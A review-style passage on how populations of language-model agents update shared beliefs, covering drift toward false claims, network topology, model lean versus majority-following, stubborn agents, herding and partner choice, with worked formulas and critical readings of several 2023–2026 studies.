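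Dhayalkar reads the credence from token probabilities, averaging over every possible first digit d₁ and second digit d₂:

x′ = (1/99) Σ (10d₁ + d₂) p(d₁) p(d₂ | d₁).

If a model put 70 percent probability on "80" and 30 percent on "90", the weighted average would be 83, and its credence would be 83/99, or about 0.84. Using the probabilities directly avoids sampling noise, and repeated readings of the same context differ by less than 0.005. Two of the models split numbers into tokens differently, so the method needed small changes for them.

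He then calculates how far the agent moved towards its peer, as a fraction of the gap between them:

realized weight = (x′ − x) / (x_peer − x).

An agent that starts at 0.50, hears 0.80 and moves to 0.65 has moved half of the way to 0.80, so its realized weight is 0.5. If it moves to 0.86, the weight is 1.2, and if it moves to 0.44, the weight is −0.2. DeGroot's model allows only weights from 0 to 1.

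The experiment tested each model on every combination of 45 claims, seven starting credences, seven peer credences and four wordings, for a total of 8,820 exchanges. Another 315 trials per model asked it to reconsider without any peer message. The eight models together produced 73,080 measurements. A third of the claims were true, a third were popular myths, and the rest had no settled answer.

| Model | Updates outside the range of the two opinions | Updates away from the peer | Average drift on true claims | Average drift on false claims |
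|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68% | 22% | +0.229 | +0.248 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% | 19% | +0.100 | +0.096 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22% | 8% | +0.003 | −0.070 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 22% | +0.069 | −0.025 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34% | 13% | +0.102 | −0.015 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% | 24% | +0.107 | −0.040 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 14% | +0.187 | −0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 5% | +0.050 | −0.084 |

The first column is weaker evidence against averaging than it appears. In a seventh of the exchanges, the agent and its peer start with the same credence, so almost any change takes the agent outside the range. Models also change their credence when they reconsider without a peer. If we count only updates that go against this solitary change, the share falls to between 4 and 13 percent for seven of the models, and to 38 percent for the smallest.

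Dhayalkar describes the negative weights as active repulsion, which seems too strong. He wrote the starting credence into the chat history, and the model might never have given it. Suppose the history has an agent giving "Bats are blind" a credence of 50 percent, and the agent is then shown a peer's credence of 80 percent and moves to 20. Its realized weight is −1. But it would also land at about 20 percent if it gave a weight of 0.2 to its stated credence, 0.1 to its peer's and 0.7 to its own view that the claim is only 3 percent likely. The peer would then have pulled it slightly upwards while its own knowledge pulled it down much harder. Dhayalkar is right that no average of the two visible opinions can produce this update, but an average that includes the model's own opinion can. Probine and colleagues found the same kind of pull towards a model's own opinion.

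For most models, the realized weight also changed with the wording of the peer's message, which could be a plain estimate, the same estimate from someone "certain" or "just guessing", or a longer but neutral version. Length did not explain the difference. Dhayalkar then simulated populations that differed only in the wording. Assertive messages led to a lower final average credence than plain ones for seven of the eight models (0.48 versus 0.76 for Qwen2.5-7B), so a peer that sounds certain isn't always more persuasive.

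### Drift towards true and false beliefs

*Drift* is a model's tendency to move towards one answer in each exchange, regardless of its partner's message. Dhayalkar measures it by showing each of two agents the other's credence and checking whether their average credence changes. The average would stay the same if both agents moved the same fraction of the way towards each other.

Suppose every exchange raises the population's mean credence m by the same amount b. After T steps it is

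m(T) = min(1, m(0) + Tb).

With a starting mean of 0.3 and b = 0.01, the mean has to rise by 0.7, so the population reaches certainty after 70 steps. With the drift of 0.096 that Dhayalkar measured for Qwen2.5-1.5B on false claims, it would take eight steps. The starting mean affects only how long this takes. The formula does not depend on whether the claim is true. The two smallest Qwen models drifted upwards about as much on myths as on facts, so they were agreeing with whatever the claim said rather than weighing evidence.

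Drift can't be constant at every credence. An agent at 0.95 can't rise by another 0.1, and a model may be pulled towards an intermediate credence instead of towards certainty. If a population starts at 0.3 with the same step of 0.01 but is pulled towards 0.75, it reaches only 0.66 after 70 steps and never passes 0.75.

The average drift does not always predict the direction in which credence moves. On false claims it is slightly negative for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, so the formula predicts that their credence will fall. But when Dhayalkar put 12 real agents together for eight rounds, groups running these two models finished at credences of 0.73 and 0.79 on false claims. One possible reason is that the average covers 15 myths, four wordings and many pairs of agents with widely different credences, whereas the groups discussed only two of the myths, used plain messages and may have spent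 much of their time with similar credences. Predicting where a population will go requires knowing the drift at the credences it passes through.

The groups of 12 are the best evidence that drift matters in practice. Dhayalkar ran 640 of these groups on four kinds of network, with real models making every update. In 6 to 26 percent of rounds, depending on the model, the gap between the highest and lowest credence grew, which never happened when Dhayalkar replayed the same encounters with DeGroot's rule. Some models did well on false claims, with Llama-3.1-8B groups finishing at 0.14 and Gemma-2-9B groups at 0.35. Size alone doesn't explain the difference between models, because the 3B Qwen model also rejected the false claims while the 7B Qwen model accepted them. But the 3B model's groups also ended below 0.5 on the true claim, so their rejection of the false ones is weak evidence that the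 model can tell the two apart.

The results for populations of 10,000 agents are simulations. Dhayalkar turned each model's measured exchanges into a rule, filling in the values between measurements, and applied the rule for 30 rounds without querying the model again. Populations using the rules of four models, including Qwen2.5-7B, came to believe false claims in most or all runs. For every model, the rule predicted the next step of the real 12-agent groups better than DeGroot's rule did. This is some reason to trust the simulations, but small errors can build up over 30 rounds. The work is a single-author preprint, and four of the eight models ran in a compressed 4-bit version.

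### Whether the network matters

Dhayalkar's title states that network topology (who is connected to whom) does not matter. In his simulations of 10,000 agents on 27 networks, connectivity on its own explained zero percent of the variation in the final mean credence. In the real groups of 12 agents, changing the network moved the final credence on false claims by at most 0.11, compared with up to 0.82 for changing the model.

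Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, come to nearly the opposite conclusion. Their agents play a naming game like the one Ashery and colleagues used, choosing between two words and earning a reward for matching a partner. Here too the large populations are simulated, using the probabilities with which a language model would choose each word given each possible memory of the last five encounters. An earlier study had extracted these probabilities from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. Passaro and colleagues ran populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents on a fully connected network and three sparser ones.

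With the words "young" and "old", the Llama population never reached consensus when any agent could meet any other. When each agent had four fixed partners, the population reached consensus in every run at every population size. The effect depended on agents meeting the same neighbours repeatedly, since it disappeared when the simulation reshuffled partners before each encounter. Presumably a few neighbours can settle on a word between themselves and pass it on, whereas random partners keep reintroducing the other word. This result was unusual. Of the other 43 combinations of model and word pair, 42 reached consensus on every network, and one, also a Llama pair, almost never did on any.

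The network had more consistent effects on how quickly agents agreed and on how hard it was to overturn a convention. For three of the four models, agents in sparser networks took longer to agree, up to 12 times as long for one word pair. Passaro and colleagues also added agents that never change their word and counted how many it took to overturn an established convention. On the network with the most pronounced hubs, the median number needed was 3 percent of the population if these agents occupied the hubs, 16 percent if they were placed at random, and 35 percent if they had the fewest connections.

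Much of the conflict between the two papers comes from what they measure. Dhayalkar's case rests on the agents' average final credence, where DeGroot's model wouldn't predict much of a network effect either. If 10,000 agents start with opinions unrelated to their positions in the network and no small group dominates, any weighted average of those opinions will be close to the plain average. Connectivity is supposed to determine how fast agents agree, and Yazici and colleagues and Passaro and colleagues both find that it affects speed. The naming game's closest equivalent to a final credence is the winning word, and on that measure Passaro and colleagues' results largely agree with Dhayalkar's. In 40 of the 42 combinations, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With 100,000 agents, "she" won every run when all agents were connected to each other, and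 "he" won every run when each agent had four partners.

The tasks differ as well. An agent that reports its credence in a fact tends to move towards the answer its model already leans towards, so the network has little influence on the result. In the naming game either word is acceptable, so local clusters can affect the outcome. Passaro's agents also remember five encounters, so neighbours come to share a history, while Dhayalkar's simulated agents keep only their current credence. This may explain why agents that never change have such different effects. In Dhayalkar's simulations, fixing up to 10 percent of agents at a credence of 0.95 moved the final mean credence by no more than 0.15, though it often prevented consensus.

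Even so, topology can matter. It affects naming conventions, and for credences the evidence that it does not matter mostly concerns the final average. The model is the first thing to examine when predicting whether a group of agents will come to believe a myth. The network becomes important when predicting how long agreement takes or how few agents could overturn it.

### Predicting a population from one agent

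Both sets of large simulations rely on the assumption that measurements of single agents can represent a population. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested this assumption on the spread of social-media posts. They placed 1,000 agents running Mistral 7B on a network and told each agent how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post. The agent then decided whether to share it too, and got another chance whenever more of those accounts did.

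In a separate test, a single agent decided whether to share a post 200 times for each combination of total contacts and sharing contacts. Its response could differ greatly even when the proportion of sharing contacts was the same. With 2 sharing contacts out of 10, it shared at most 1 percent of the time, but with 20 out of 100 it shared between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post.

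Because agents get repeated chances, the probability that one has shared by the time m contacts have done so is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

If an agent has a 10 percent chance of sharing a post after the first contact, 30 percent after the second and 60 percent after the third, the probability that it has shared the post by the third contact is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 75 percent. Baumann and Starnini used such probabilities in an existing theory of cascades. The theory predicted how far each of four posts would spread among the live agents, and how many agents had to share a post at the start for it to take off. Two of the posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

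The predictions became inaccurate when Baumann and Starnini replaced f with an average over agents with different numbers of contacts. On a network with hubs, this changed the predicted reach of a post by 17 to 38 percentage points on average. On every network, the averaged response overestimated how easily three of the posts would spread. For the fourth post, about gun rights, it did the same on two networks but failed to predict a large cascade on the third, the sparsest, so no single correction would have fixed the predictions.

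The success is less surprising because each decision was a new query that contained only the post and the two counts, so f captured everything the agent could respond to. Describing an agent that has a memory or reads its contacts' arguments would take many more measurements. The experiment also covers only one model and one prompt, and it measures sharing rather than belief. An agent told to maximise engagement may share a post without believing it. But the warning about context probably applies more widely. A rule measured with one peer at a time, such as Dhayalkar's, may not hold in a debate where each agent reads four replies at once.

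### Mixed groups and frontier models

Most of these measurements come from small or older models. Dhayalkar's method can't be applied directly to GPT, Claude or Gemini, because their developers often don't provide full token probabilities. Choices between labels are easier to observe. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied them in seven model families, including GPT-5, Claude 5 and Gemini Flash models up to version 3.8.

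Each population had 24 agents, eight from each of three models in a family. An agent's memory held the last 20 labels it had heard. It started with 20 copies of its own model's label, a meaningless string such as "fmhja". At each step, one randomly chosen agent gave a label to another agent, which added it to its memory and dropped the oldest one. The prompt did not mention a reward or a goal of agreement.

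The strongest model's label won most often in every family. In trials with only two models and 12 agents of each, the larger model's label won 81 percent of the time for Claude and 67 percent for GPT-5. Minegishi and colleagues also mixed three models of about the same size from different families. The models' labels won 39, 36 and 25 percent of trials, fairly close to the third expected by chance.

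The labels were meaningless, so the stronger models can't have won by choosing a better one. Minegishi and colleagues attribute the result to how consistently a model repeats the most common label in its memory. An agent with 12 copies of one label in memory and 8 of another would give the first 60 percent of the time if it chose in proportion to the counts. An agent that strongly favours the majority might give it 90 percent of the time, so its partners would receive that label more often. The researchers estimated the strength of this tendency from the runs with open-weight models and found that it increased with model size. For Gemma 4, it was 2.52 in the smallest model and 3.44 in the largest, whose label won 78 percent of trials. The researchers suspect that larger models favour the majority more because they are better at picking up patterns from their context, but haven't shown this.

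In DeGroot's terms, the stronger model has more influence because other agents sway it less. They do sway it to some extent, since in the three-model populations the strongest model's agents also moved towards a mixture of labels before the group settled on their label. An experiment with meaningless labels can't show whether frontier agents drift towards false claims. If the stronger model leads in the same way on factual questions, a mixed group will adopt its mistakes as well as its correct answers.

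## Whether a biased starting distribution decides the outcome

If nine of ten copies of a model say yes before reading one another's answers, and all ten say yes a few rounds later, the starting majority may not have caused the agreement. A model that leans towards yes could have produced both.

"Initial bias" can mean three things. A *skewed start* is a lopsided split of first answers, whatever produced it. A *lean* is a preference built into the model, and it produces the drift that Dhayalkar measured. The third is the influence of a few agents that answer before the rest or never change their answer (*stubborn agents*). A skewed start can fade because it exists only at the beginning, while a lean persists because every agent brings it to every exchange. Stubborn agents also keep influencing the others, and they can favor the same answer as the model's lean or a different one.

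When agents choose their own first answers, the skew in those answers mostly reflects the model's existing bias. To test whether the starting distribution itself affects the outcome, an experimenter has to assign the agents first answers that the model would not have chosen.

### Fewer disagreements, by arithmetic alone

If a share q of a large population says yes, two randomly paired agents disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 50 percent for an even split and 18 percent for a 90/10 split. The skew therefore raises the share of encounters in which agents agree from 50 to 82 percent. If agents reassess in half of their disagreements under both splits, and at no other time, the skew also cuts the share of encounters in which they reassess from 25 to 9 percent.

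An agent in the minority meets more of the remaining disagreement than an agent in the majority. When 90 percent of agents say yes and 10 percent say no, an agent that says no meets disagreement in 90 percent of its encounters, and an agent that says yes meets it in 10 percent. The agent that says no reassesses in 45 percent of its encounters, and the agent that says yes in 5 percent.

This pressure does not necessarily shrink the minority. Suppose each agent that reassesses adopts its partner's answer. In a typical round, 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 4.5 percent of the population switches from yes to no, and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 4.5 percent switches from no to yes, so the expected split does not change. Chance will eventually carry a finite population to unanimity, with a 90 percent probability of ending at yes, the same as the starting share, and a 10 percent probability of ending at no.

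The starting distribution matters more if agents exaggerate majorities. If each agent reads the answers of three others chosen at random and adopts the majority answer among them, an answer held by 90 percent of agents rises to 97 percent after one round and 99.8 percent after two. Even an answer held by 60 percent rises to 65 percent after one round.

### Majority-following against a built-in lean

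A formula that physicists developed for magnets shows when majority-following preserves a skewed start and when a lean overrides it:

m = tanh(Jm + h).

Here m is the share of agents that say yes minus the share that say no, and runs from −1 to 1. J measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures the lean towards yes. The formula assumes that an agent says yes with odds of e^(2(Jm + h)) to 1. The right-hand side is then the average m of the agents' next answers, and if it equals the current m, the population is at a possible resting point.

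With J = 1.5 and no lean, an agent that sees 60 percent of the population say yes (m = 0.2) will say yes with a probability of 65 percent, so small majorities grow. They stop growing at m ≈ 0.86, where 93 percent say yes, or at m ≈ −0.86, where 93 percent say no. The starting majority determines which of these the population reaches. An exactly even split also persists, unless chance creates an imbalance, which then grows.

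With a small lean of h = 0.1, an agent facing an even split says yes 55 percent of the time. There are still two stable outcomes, one with about 95 percent saying yes and one with about 10 percent, but a population now needs only 40 percent of its first answers to be yes to reach the higher one. Once h exceeds about 0.21, the lower outcome disappears, and every population ends up at the higher one, even if its first answers were all no.

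A lean of 0.21 is small. An agent with that lean says yes 60 percent of the time when facing an even split. For several strengths of majority-following, the table gives the largest lean at which an initial majority opposed to it can persist.

| J | Majority share at rest with no lean | Largest lean a contrary start survives (h) | The same lean, as the chance of saying yes at an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
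| 1.2 | 83% | 0.06 | 53% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 0.21 | 60% |
| 2 | 98% | 0.53 | 74% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 1.30 | 93% |

If J is 1 or less, agents do not exaggerate majorities, and only one outcome exists whatever the start.

A biased start can affect a population for many rounds even when it doesn't decide the final outcome. With J = 1.5 and h = 0.25, a population that starts with a unanimous no eventually settles on yes, but after ten rounds about three quarters of the agents still say no. The majority changes only in round 16, and by round 20 about 95 percent say yes. An experimenter who stopped after ten rounds would report that the initial error had persisted.

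### Estimates of both forces in language models

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) applies this formula to debates. Here J is the strength of conformity multiplied by the number of agents each agent reads and divided by the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. The lean is also divided by the temperature, so lowering the temperature strengthens both J and the lean.

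She tested the predictions on 11 models, which chose between the symbols O and I or assigned sets of tasks to a woman's or a man's name. Neither choice has a correct answer. She could bias a model toward one option by raising the probability of that option's token. Even weak biases led to near-unanimity at low temperatures, but not at high ones. The same pattern appeared when ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents built stock portfolios over seven rounds. At a temperature of 0.1, a moderate initial preference for American stocks became a consensus within one or two rounds of discussion, while groups at 0.8 or 1.4 were less prone to this.

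Part of this agreement would arise without any discussion. An agent that says yes 60 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 has odds of 1.5 to 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, or 58 to 1, so the agent says yes 98 percent of the time even when it is alone. Varying the temperature therefore can't show whether agents agree because they conform or because they started with the same bias.

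Okawa also estimated conformity and lean directly, from how each round's split depended on the previous one. On the task with names, the Llama models and the base Qwen models showed clear conformity and little lean, and DeepSeek V3 showed the strongest conformity. The GPT models had negative conformity, meaning they moved slightly away from the majority. If that estimate is right, GPT agents can't be reaching agreement on this task by following the majority, and a lean sharpened by low temperature is the more likely explanation. In all these experiments the models gave their own first answers, so the results concern the lean more than the starting distribution.

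A second physics paper, De Nobili's *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), finds leans so strong that neighbours have little effect. De Nobili placed copies of a small open-weight model on a square grid of up to 35 by 35 sites. Each agent held the state yes or no. The program repeatedly picked an agent, listed the states of its four neighbours, and asked which state it would like to have. De Nobili fitted the log-odds of yes to a lean plus a fixed amount per neighbour.

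| Model | Temperature | Lean (h) | Pull per neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | lowest tested | about 2.8 | about 0.35 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | low | about 2.7 | about 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.4 | about 1.3 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

De Nobili finds that the lean of Llama 3.1 8B is about eight times as large as the pull of one neighbour. Since every agent has four neighbours, it is fairer to compare the lean, 2.8, with their combined pull, 4 × 0.35 = 1.4. The lean is still twice as large, and on these estimates an agent whose four neighbours all say no will say yes 94 percent of the time. In the formula, J would be 1.4, and a start contrary to the lean would survive only if the lean were below about 0.15, but the estimated lean is 18 times that.

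When De Nobili swapped "yes" and "no" in the prompts and in the recording of replies, populations of Llama and Phi agents ended in nearly the mirror-image state. This confirms that their agreement comes from a tendency to favor the word "yes", whichever side it stands for.

The prompt probably makes the models' bias look more important than it would be in a debate, because it gives agents no question to answer and no reason to care what their neighbours say. De Nobili reports that changing the prompt could alter the balance dramatically. The estimates show that a population of small models can reach agreement almost entirely through a shared preference for a word, but they are little evidence of how the same models would weigh their peers' arguments.

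### Starting a population on the wrong side

The most direct test is to start with a majority that holds a false belief. Chuang, Goyal and colleagues did this in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (2023), using ten agents running GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Each agent had a persona and an initial opinion between −2 (strongly disagree) and +2 (strongly agree). In each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet and another read it and reported its view.

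In one run, all ten agents began by strongly agreeing that global warming is a government conspiracy. They finished at an average of −1.3, so they had come to disagree. In another run, all ten began by strongly disagreeing that global warming is real, and they finished at −1.2, still disagreeing. The initial belief was much the same in both runs, but correcting it meant rejecting a false statement in the first and endorsing a true one in the second.

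Chuang and colleagues conclude that the model's bias towards the truth is robust to the starting distribution. That seems too strong, because the second group never crossed over to the correct side. Each agent read only ten tweets on average, so the experiment can't show whether a population is stuck or changing slowly. When two of the ten agents started on the correct side, the group did shift towards acknowledging the facts.

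The drift towards the truth also appeared when agents reported their opinions repeatedly without interacting. The agents' own lean therefore caused at least part of the drift, and conversation may have contributed little. Agents that were more attached to their first opinions behaved differently. Across 15 topics, with first opinions spread evenly over the scale, Chuang and colleagues told agents to believe only information that supported their views. When the claims were true, the standard deviation of opinions rose only from 1.49 to 1.52. The starting distribution decided the outcome there only in the sense that the agents hardly changed their opinions.

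Another result is possible when there are more than two options. In *On the Principles behind Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cisneros-Velarde (2024) gave each of 18 agents an opinion about whether an item should receive full, partial or no funding. Random pairs then exchanged views for 90 rounds. The ten starting distributions ranged from an even three-way split to unanimity.

In a test using Llama 3 70B, a neutral item and no memory of past opinions, 16 of 18 agents initially favoured full funding and one favoured each of the two alternatives. By the end, 93 percent favoured partial funding, compared with 97 percent after an even three-way split. The initial majority made almost no difference because the agents preferred a compromise. It mattered more when agents could see their own past opinions, with 28 percent still favouring full funding at the end, compared with 7 percent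 without memory.

Agents that already agreed with each other kept their position, often citing the agreement as their reason. This made unanimous populations stable, but near-unanimity was not enough. When 16 of 18 agents favoured full funding, only 22 percent of possible pairs disagreed, but their encounters were enough to introduce partial funding, which then spread.

The effect of the starting distribution also depended on the item being funded. When the item was "destructive bombs", an even three-way split ended with 66 percent of Llama agents for partial funding. Starting with 16 agents for full funding ended with 83 percent in the no-funding category, which includes refusals to name an amount. The skewed start made a large difference, but in the opposite direction from what majority-following predicts. Results varied widely between runs, so the exact percentages are less reliable than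 the direction.

In other experiments, populations stayed on the wrong side. According to a summary in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), the agents in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) became trapped in states opposed to their own preferences. The formula allows this when agents follow the majority strongly, their lean is weak and the population starts far enough on the other side. Conformity and lean both vary between models and tasks, so these results are consistent with those in which populations escape a false start.

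### A few early voices

A population can also become skewed by accident, depending on who speaks first. Hashemi and colleagues tested this with a version of the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs in parallel online "worlds". In some worlds, they could see how often others had downloaded each song.

The new version used 48 computer-generated songs, which the agents saw as titles and lyrics. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. For each of 13 models, the 1,440 agents in one world saw no information about earlier choices. In eight worlds of 720 agents, they saw how many recommendations each song had so far, and in eight more, the titles were also sorted by popularity. All counts started at zero, and every agent acted once.

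The first 30 agents in a world can make at most 120 recommendations, or 2.5 per song, so many early differences between songs are due to chance. Even so, a song's popularity among the first 30 agents predicted its later popularity better than its appeal in the world without counts did. This was true for 12 of the 13 models when titles appeared in random order and for all 13 when popular titles came first. Among the human participants, it was true only when popular songs came first.

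Worlds that ran on the same model with the same songs therefore ended up with different hits. For the eight models without built-in reasoning, a song's share of recommendations differed between worlds more than twice as much as it did for humans. The five reasoning models averaged only modestly above the human level, and GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell slightly below it when titles appeared in order of popularity. Models with higher scores on a general capability index also departed less from their independent choices (the rank correlation was −0.85 with sorted titles and −0.55 without sorting).

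Human choices tended to recover from a bad start. In 15 of 16 human worlds, the second half of downloads matched the songs' appeal better than the first half. The average correlation with appeal rose from 0.63 to 0.77 in the experiment without sorting and from 0.58 to 0.66 in the experiment with sorting. For the language models, the correlation sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and the average change was close to zero when titles were sorted.

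The researchers stress that the comparison with humans is loose, because people listened to different songs, chose how many to sample, and downloaded them instead of recommending them. Comparing worlds of the same model avoids this problem and shows that a small accidental lead can last. But in every population, popular songs still tended to be the ones that agents also chose independently, so the lead didn't determine everything. Herding weakened when agents could pick 12 titles instead of four, probably in part because a song that nobody picks can't recover.

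Each agent acted only once, so none changed its mind. The skew persisted because newcomers followed it. This resembles the cascades that economists describe, except that there is no correct song, so nobody can call the result wrong.

### Stubborn voices, and a lean that appears only in company

Agents' first answers don't always show which option the population will come to favor. In the naming game of Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, populations developed a collective preference for some names even when individual agents had shown none. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) extends this finding and reports that interaction could amplify agents' individual biases, create new ones or override existing ones, and that the effect of group size depended on the model.

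A small asymmetry in how agents react to a mismatch is enough to create such a preference. Suppose agents first choose between two names, A and B, with equal probability, so that testing each agent once, alone, would show no bias. After a mismatch, an agent that said A switches to B 97 percent of the time, and one that said B switches to A 90 percent of the time. Half of the first encounters end in a mismatch. Among the agents in those encounters, only (0.03 + 0.90)/2 = 46.5 percent choose A next, so A's share in the whole population falls from 50 to about 48 percent. Majority-following can then widen the gap between A and B.

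Ashery and colleagues also found that a committed minority, agents that never change their choice of name, could overturn an established convention. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) studied whether such a minority can shift opinions on public issues. They ran populations of 50 agents on a Llama 3.2 model for ten rounds. Between zero and ten of the agents always held the opinion +2 on a scale from −2 to +2. The others started between −1 and +1, read everyone's opinions and reasons, and could move by at most one point per round.

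| Topic | Average shift with no fixed agents | Average shift with ten fixed agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety regulation | 0.02 | 1.49 | 1.47 |
| Vaccine mandates | 0.66 | 1.89 | 1.23 |
| Stricter immigration policy | 0.78 | 1.91 | 1.13 |
| Climate action | 0.77 | 1.92 | 1.15 |

On three of the four topics, agents moved towards the fixed agents' opinion even when no fixed agents were present. Part of the apparent influence was therefore the model's own lean, and only comparing the first two columns shows how much. The fixed agents also had a large effect, but they always took a side that the model already favoured or at least didn't oppose. The experiment therefore can't show whether ten fixed agents could move the others against the model's lean.

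Berjawi and colleagues say that the agents are more susceptible to a minority than classical models predict, but this depends on the classical model. They used a Friedkin–Johnsen model in which agents gave half of their weight to their first opinions, and its average shift with ten fixed agents was only 0.47. Under DeGroot's rule, if each of the 40 other agents averages the opinions of the 49 agents around it, the distance to +2 shrinks to 39/49 of its previous value each round. An average that starts at 0 would reach 1.80 after ten rounds. The Llama agents shifted less than that on AI safety regulation. They were less attached to their first opinions than the Friedkin–Johnsen model assumed, and this doesn't require language to have any special persuasive power.

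### What a skewed start does to agreement and revision

A skewed start means higher agreement at the outset, but not necessarily at the end. In the formula with J = 1.5 and no lean, populations that start at 51/49 and 90/10 both settle at about 93/7. The skew determines which side wins, and a larger skew makes the population settle sooner.

The time saved matters a lot in a short debate. After three rounds, the first population has reached 53/47, while the second is at 93/7. Skewed starts should therefore raise the observed agreement when debates are short. They should also raise it when agents are strongly attached to their first answers, because the initial majority then stays in place.

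When a model leans strongly toward one answer, a starting majority for the opposite answer gives agents more occasions to reassess their beliefs than a majority that already matches the lean. If 90 percent of agents begin by saying no and the lean eventually brings them to yes, the population has to pass through an even split. Agreement therefore falls before it rises, and the chance that two interacting agents disagree climbs from 0.18 at the start to 0.50 at the even split.

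Few of these experiments measured whether agents reassess less. Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*. They placed 48 agents on a network and asked them about 20 medical statements, some true and some false. After giving a first answer, each agent saw a summary of its neighbours' answers and answered again, for ten rounds. The agents used 15 models from the Llama 3 family, each with eight billion parameters. One was a generalist, and the others had extra training in fields such as medicine, chemistry or mathematics.

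The researchers used token probabilities to measure each agent's credences in "correct", "incorrect" and "neither", and recorded how much probability moved between the three answers in each round. If an agent goes from 60, 30 and 10 percent to 63, 27 and 10 percent, the recorded movement is 0.03.

Populations of identical generalists with identical roles started in complete agreement, and their agents moved 0.03 per round. When the agents had randomly assigned roles, such as "mathematician" or "chemist", 65 percent of runs still started in complete agreement, and the average movement was 0.06 to 0.07. Adding specialist models lowered the average starting agreement to 70 percent and increased movement further. Agreement in these mixed populations then rose by 17 to 19 percentage points but stayed below the level that generalists with random roles reached.

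The populations that agreed more at the start thus revised less, as the 2q(1 − q) calculation would suggest. But the populations also differed in their models and roles, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the starting split. The specialists may have revised more because they met more disagreement or because their extra training made them easier to persuade. Even the agents in the unanimous populations revised a little.

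Savcisens and colleagues also fitted simple rules to their data. A rule based only on an agent's current answer and the split in the whole population reproduced the path of agreement with 92 to 98 percent fidelity, depending on the population. This gives some support to formulas like the one above, which also rely on the overall split.

None of these studies measured reassessment itself, as opposed to revision. To test whether a skewed start only reduces the number of disagreements or also makes agents less willing to respond to them, an experimenter would have to assign first answers to copies of one model in different proportions, such as 50/50 and 90/10, and count revisions separately after agreeing and disagreeing encounters. If agents were equally likely to revise after a disagreement in both conditions, the fall in reassessment would come entirely from meeting fewer dissenters. A lower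 rate at 90/10 would mean that the skew had also made agents less likely to revise after a disagreement.

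## What happens when agents choose their own partners

In most of the populations described so far, a program paired the agents at random or fixed their neighbours in advance. Agents that can choose their partners may prefer those who already share their answer, a form of what sociologists call *homophily*. Such agents will agree more with the partners they meet and will probably reassess their beliefs less, but the population as a whole may agree less.

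### The arithmetic of like-minded partners

Suppose an agent meets a like-minded partner with probability h, and otherwise meets a partner drawn at random from a large population. It can meet disagreement only in the second case, so

chance of meeting disagreement = (1 − h) × 2q(1 − q),

where q is the share of agents that say yes and 2q(1 − q) is the chance of disagreement under random pairing. At an even split with h = 0.8, the result is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Partners agree in 90 percent of encounters, although the population is as divided as it can be. An observer who saw only those encounters and assumed random pairing would infer a split of about 95 to 5.

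| h | Disagreement at a 50/50 split | Disagreement at a 90/10 split | Disagreement met by a minority agent at 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 18% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 9% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 3.6% | 18% |
| 0.95 | 2.5% | 0.9% | 4.5% |

The last column shows that choosing partners reduces disagreement most for agents in a small minority. These agents normally face constant disagreement, and pairing with like-minded partners removes most of it.

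Agents also reassess their beliefs less often. If they again reassess in half of their disagreements and a tenth of their agreements, raising h from 0 to 0.8 at an even split cuts reassessment from 30 to 14 percent of interactions.

A fixed preference for similar partners delays agreement across the population but does not necessarily prevent it. Suppose two camps of equal size hold different credences, and in each round every agent moves halfway towards its partner's credence. With random pairing, the gap between the camps' averages halves every round. With h = 0.8, an agent meets the other camp only one time in ten, so the gap shrinks by 10 percent a round and takes between six and seven rounds to halve.

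The division lasts only if another process sustains it. Agents may ignore others whose opinions differ too much from their own, as in the bounded-confidence models, or their preference for similar partners may grow as they talk, while each camp becomes more certain. Two simulations show how this second process can start among agents whose only goal is to be accurate.

### Trust without feedback

An agent that selects for accurate advisers may come to favour like-minded ones, even if it has no preference for agreement itself. If it isn't told which answers were correct, it has to judge advisers by comparing their answers with its own. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, studied this tendency in people and then simulated its effects in a population.

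On a question with two options, an agent of accuracy a and an adviser of accuracy b, whose errors are independent, agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

An agent that is right 70 percent of the time will agree with a 90 percent accurate adviser in 66 percent of cases, and with a 60 percent accurate one in 54 percent. The agreement rates are lower than the advisers' accuracy but rank them correctly. This ranking fails when errors are shared. An adviser that makes exactly the agent's mistakes is right only 70 percent of the time but agrees in every case, so it appears better than the 90 percent accurate adviser.

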